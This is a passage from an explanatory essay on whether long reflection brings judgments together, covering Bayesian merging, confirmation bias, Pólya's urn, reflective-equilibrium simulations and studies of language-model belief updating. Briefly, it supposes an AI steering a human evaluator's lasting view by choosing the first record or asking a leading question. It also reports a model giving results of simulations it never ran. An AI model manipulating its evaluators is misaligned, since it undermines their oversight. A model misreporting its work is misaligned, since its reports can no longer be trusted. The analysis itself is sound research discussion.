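Evaluators whose opinions merge can also both be wrong. If 75% of moves succeed, but the evaluators consider only 90% and 60%, enough records will make both of them almost certain that the rate is 60%. They can also agree about what future records will show while disagreeing about why. Suppose all the records come from the company that sells the database. One evaluator thinks the company is honest and that 90% of moves succeed. The other thinks it reports nine successes in ten whatever happens. Both expect the same reports in future, so no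 number of reports will settle which of them is right about the moves.

In practice, the evaluators may not keep receiving the same evidence either. If one hospital approves its move and another rejects an identical plan, only the first learns how the move went. A low opinion of weekend moves can therefore last because it keeps a hospital from getting the experience that would correct it.

The theorem helps least with values, because the records would be the same even if record-keeping mattered more. Living with a decision may teach people what they value, but it may also change what they value, and the staff who get the new database have different experiences from the staff who keep the old one.

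### First impressions that harden

Even with endless evidence on a purely factual question, people can become more and more certain of the wrong answer if they misread what they see. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag showed how in *First Impressions Matter* (1999), using a mathematical model of confirmation bias. In the model, a person has to decide between two hypotheses that start out equally likely. Each new signal points to the true one with a fixed probability above 1/2. The person reads a signal correctly if they are undecided or if it supports the hypothesis they favour, but they sometimes misread a signal against that hypothesis as support for it. They don't know that they do this, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they think they saw.

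Suppose each record that the hospital evaluator reads has a 0.6 chance of pointing to the truth, and the evaluator misreads half the records that contradict their current view. While they favour the wrong hypothesis, 40% of the records support it, and they misread another 30% as supporting it. So 70% of what they read seems to support it, and on average each record makes them more confident.

| First record | Chance of ending up almost certain of the wrong hypothesis |
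| --- | --- |
| Points to the truth | 8% |
| Points away from the truth | 72% |
| Not yet known | 34% |

An evaluator who read every record correctly would have no chance of ending this way. The trap appears only if the rate of misreading exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the chance that a record points to the truth. In this example, the threshold is 1/6. Below it, the evaluator may favour the wrong hypothesis for a long time but will eventually abandon it.

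An AI that chose only the first record could therefore strongly affect the evaluator's permanent opinion. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because two evaluators who misread different records haven't, in effect, received the same evidence. Rabin and Schrag's assumption that people never notice the problem is also strong. A hospital could prevent such misreading by having someone who doesn't know the evaluator's current view classify each record before the evaluator sees it.

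### Settling down without a unique answer

Someone who has thought about a question for years and no longer changes their mind may not have been bound to reach that answer. A simple random process, Pólya's urn, shows why.

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The proportion of red balls is certain to converge, but the limit is random, and before the first draw every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In the long run, a quarter of such urns will be less than 25% red and another quarter more than 75% red.

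The early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the probability density of the final proportion of red balls, x, becomes 2x. Red then has a 1 − (1/2)², or 3/4, chance of ending up in the majority. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw changes the proportion by less than one percentage point.

Each draw from the urn might stand for a consideration that comes to the evaluator's mind. Thinking about patients waiting for their records could make similar thoughts more likely next time, until the evaluator has a settled view about disruption. Nobody has shown that human reflection follows the urn's rule, and the balls aren't evidence about anything outside the urn. The analogy shows only that a process can settle every time it is run, but not always on the same result.

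The urn also suggests why this is hard to notice in one's own thinking. Draws from the urn have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. Someone who saw only one series of results couldn't tell whether the proportion had been fixed from the start or had developed along the way. They would have to start again several times to find out. The same coin would lead to about the same proportion every time, while a fresh urn would usually lead to a different one. People can't restart their reflection this way, though researchers can rerun a computer model from the beginning.

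### Simulating reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually describe long reflection on values as a search for reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced for a method already found in Nelson Goodman's work. Since the method doesn't fix how far principles should outweigh judgments about cases, it isn't obvious that everyone would reach the same conclusions.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. It uses a fixed list of sentences, along with the logical arguments that connect them. The simulated person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles taken from the same list. The model scores each combination on three things:

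- account, or how closely the theory's implications match the commitments
- systematicity, or how much the theory implies with how few principles
- faithfulness, or how many of the original commitments survive

The total score is a weighted average of these. The model finds the best-scoring theory for the current commitments, then the best-scoring commitments for that theory, and keeps alternating until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

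Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) illustrates this with the trolley problem. A simulated person starts by accepting that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that nobody may push a man into its path. One principle, that you must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, implies the judgments about framing and pushing but contradicts the one about diverting. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the simulated person adopts the principle and gives up the judgment about diverting. Someone else might have kept that judgment and looked for a different principle.

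Freivogel kept those weights but varied the arguments and the commitments to see how often different starting points lead to the same result. The main test used 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random sets of starting commitments for each set of arguments. About half of the 26,000 runs reached a full equilibrium, in which no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

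| What Freivogel compared | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The possible outcomes of a single starting point | Only one equilibrium in 10,440 of 13,621 cases (77%) |
| Two starting points that each led to only one equilibrium | The same equilibrium in 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%) |
| Pairs of views that someone could combine without contradiction | 7% before reflection and 31% after |

Reflection brought the simulated people closer together, but usually not to full agreement. It also drove some apart, as 17% of the pairs that started with compatible commitments reached incompatible equilibria. Freivogel attributes the overall gain in agreement to systematicity, because only a few theories imply a lot from a few principles.

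The 77% figure bears most directly on path dependence, and it is probably too optimistic. In the model, one starting point can lead to several equilibria only when two revisions score equally well and the computer chooses between them at random. At each step it compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, so no claim comes before another. A human evaluator has to take the claims one at a time, which adds the kind of order dependence that Gold and List describe. Real questions also involve far more than seven sentences. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of the method with over a hundred, and expects many more ties at that size.

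The 27% matters if an AI can influence where the evaluator starts. If the AI asks a leading question about well-rehearsed plans before the briefing, the evaluator could answer on the spot and then treat that answer as a commitment to stay faithful to.

In another test, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible set of starting commitments, 2,186 for each. A typical set of arguments led to only 22 different equilibria, so a test that uses the range of endpoints would exclude most combinations of views. But for every sentence, some equilibrium accepted it and another accepted its negation. If the hospital allowed every starting point and asked only whether to approve the plan, the range might exclude neither answer.

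The simulated people never met, but Freivogel suggests that real people who discovered they had reached very different equilibria should take this as a reason to keep revising. Talking might not be enough to bring them together, though. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to converge on a small number of them.

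People may never settle on a stable set of views. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, an online forum post, raises the possibility that someone's moral views have several equilibria, depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or none, because they keep changing their mind as they review old arguments. The proof that the simulations always stop rules out this endless change only for a person whose weights and starting commitments stay fixed. Someone who gradually came to care less about being faithful to their old views could keep revising them.

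### Good reflection on bad judgments

Agreement wouldn't be enough if everyone had started from the same mistake. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who firmly judges that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person could apply the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still hold that judgment at the end. Kelly and McGrath conclude that following the method well doesn't by itself make the resulting views reasonable, because their reasonableness also depends on whether the person had good reason for the views they started with.

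One response is to filter the starting judgments. Rawls wanted to begin with considered judgments, which exclude those people make when they are frightened, unsure or likely to gain from the answer. This filter would help an evaluator who had just seen a distressing photograph, but it could still admit a calm and confident person's judgment in favour of random killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a more permissive view that allows any judgment or intuition as a starting point. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* defends a version of this view, arguing that the method can lead to reasonable commitments without a strong external filter.

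The permissive view is more plausible for someone with many sound judgments and one terrible one, since the terrible one will probably conflict with the rest and be easy to give up. It is less plausible for someone with several bad judgments that support one another. A stricter filter would remove more bad judgments, but its designer would need to know before the reflection began which judgments were bad. Even a canonical endpoint could therefore be the wrong standard for the informed-judgment test if an AI, or anyone else, had corrupted the views that led to it.

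### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model can reflect for much longer than a hospital evaluator has time to, and researchers can record its opinion at every step. They might therefore use its conclusion after long reasoning as the informed judgment. Whether they should depends partly on whether the reasoning responds to arguments or merely strengthens the model's first opinion.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this with a property that Bayesian beliefs must have. If a Bayesian expected to be more confident tomorrow, they would already be more confident today, so nobody can predict the direction of their next change of mind from their current belief. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. He and colleagues had another model read the reasoning and estimate the belief it expressed at each step, then fitted a straight line:

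change in belief = M × earlier belief + a constant

M is the Martingale Score, which should be about zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on value-laden questions from an online debating forum. Telling models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. Random errors in estimating the beliefs can't easily explain these results, because they would push the score below zero. If the judge happened to overestimate a belief, that belief would seem to fall at the next step. On forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, which counts against the explanation that the models simply began cautiously and then became suitably confident.

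If the same pattern held for repeated runs on a single question, longer reasoning would widen the gap between paths. Suppose two briefings about the hospital plan left a model at 0.60 and 0.40. With a score of 0.103 at each step, the average gap would grow from 0.20 to about 0.33 after five steps. With the forecasting score of 0.037, it would grow to about 0.24. This is only an extrapolation, because the study compared different questions, not different paths to one verdict. Its six models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

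Having two copies of a model debate may help on factual questions, since none of the 18 debate set-ups on forecasting had a score significantly different from zero. On the value-laden questions, 17 of the 18 scores were still positive, although only four were statistically significant.

A Martingale Score of zero wouldn't prove that a model would always reach the same endpoint. The share of red balls in Pólya's urn is a martingale. If two-thirds of the balls are red now, the expected share after later draws is also two-thirds, yet the actual share can settle at almost any value. A hospital that chose a model for its low Martingale Score would have avoided one kind of bias, but it wouldn't have shown that the model would reach the same verdict on another path.

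### Stable answers can be worse answers

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in one conversation. The setup resembles an urn filled with the model's own answers, since each answer became part of the text that influenced the next. The model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized.

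The stable answers were often worse than the first ones. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when the researchers used the answer it favoured over a long series of responses. Accuracy returned to 78% when they first gave the model five answers it had produced in separate runs. Kim and colleagues also trained models to drift less, but warn that their method stabilizes a belief whether or not it is correct.

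The experiment used small models, and repeating an answer isn't the same as thinking about it. Still, the results are a clear reason not to treat stability as a sign that reflection has succeeded. If an evaluator model's verdict on the hospital plan had stopped changing, the model might have been influenced mostly by its own earlier verdicts.

### Do models give later evidence its due?

New evidence could still bring a model's paths together if the model kept responding to it. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how far models changed their odds after a piece of evidence with how far Bayes' theorem required, given the models' own probabilities. The correlation between the actual and required changes rose with model size. For example, it was 0.66 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion.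 But all the models changed their odds too little, and even a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters moved only about half as far as it should have.

A model that moved half as far every time would need about twice as much evidence, which would only slow the merging of opinions. A model that responded less and less as the evidence accumulated would be a more serious problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found signs of this in models playing games against opponents whose strategy, cards or role they had to infer. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activity. At first, changes in these beliefs correlated fairly well with the changes Bayes' theorem prescribes, but the correlation fell below half its initial value by the tenth round of a simple game, and by the third turn in poker and a game of hidden identities.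 The updates also became too small. In one model, the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover from the model's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest.

Even an endless supply of evidence may not bring different judgments together if later evidence counts for less and less. If the earlier evaluators, at 0.68 and 0.32, give each record only 80% as much weight as the one before, all the records together count for at most five times as much as the first. An endless run of successful moves would then leave the evaluators at 0.94 and 0.78, whereas both would approach certainty if they gave every record full weight.

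More recent models can avoid this when the problem is fully specified. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked models to identify a protein in an invented science from a series of experiments, and gave them the starting probabilities and the exact chances of each experimental result. Without reasoning, the models updated badly. With reasoning, they came close to the exact Bayesian answer after any number of experiments up to the maximum of six. When the calculation was too hard to do by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it hadn't run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came very close to the correct answer.

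For questions like the reliability of weekend moves, the order of the records should therefore make little difference to the result if a hospital gives a reasoning model the agreed starting probability and likelihoods. But the model in the study only had to calculate a single correct answer that the researchers' specification had already fixed, whereas the hospital plan has no such answer until someone settles the values involved.

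Without such a specification, separate runs of a model can give conflicting answers, as different people might. Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics. When the models gave each probability in a separate conversation, their answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they gave all the probabilities in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of violations fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. So a model that seems consistent throughout one long reflection might reach different conclusions in another and seem just as consistent there.

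The hospital could check this directly by measuring the order effect in a model's verdicts after short and long periods of reasoning. If the average gap between two orders fell from 0.20 to 0.02 as the reasoning got longer, that would be evidence that reflection was bringing the paths together. The hospital would also need to compare runs with the same order, because their verdicts could spread out even as the averages for the two orders converged. None of these experiments made that comparison.
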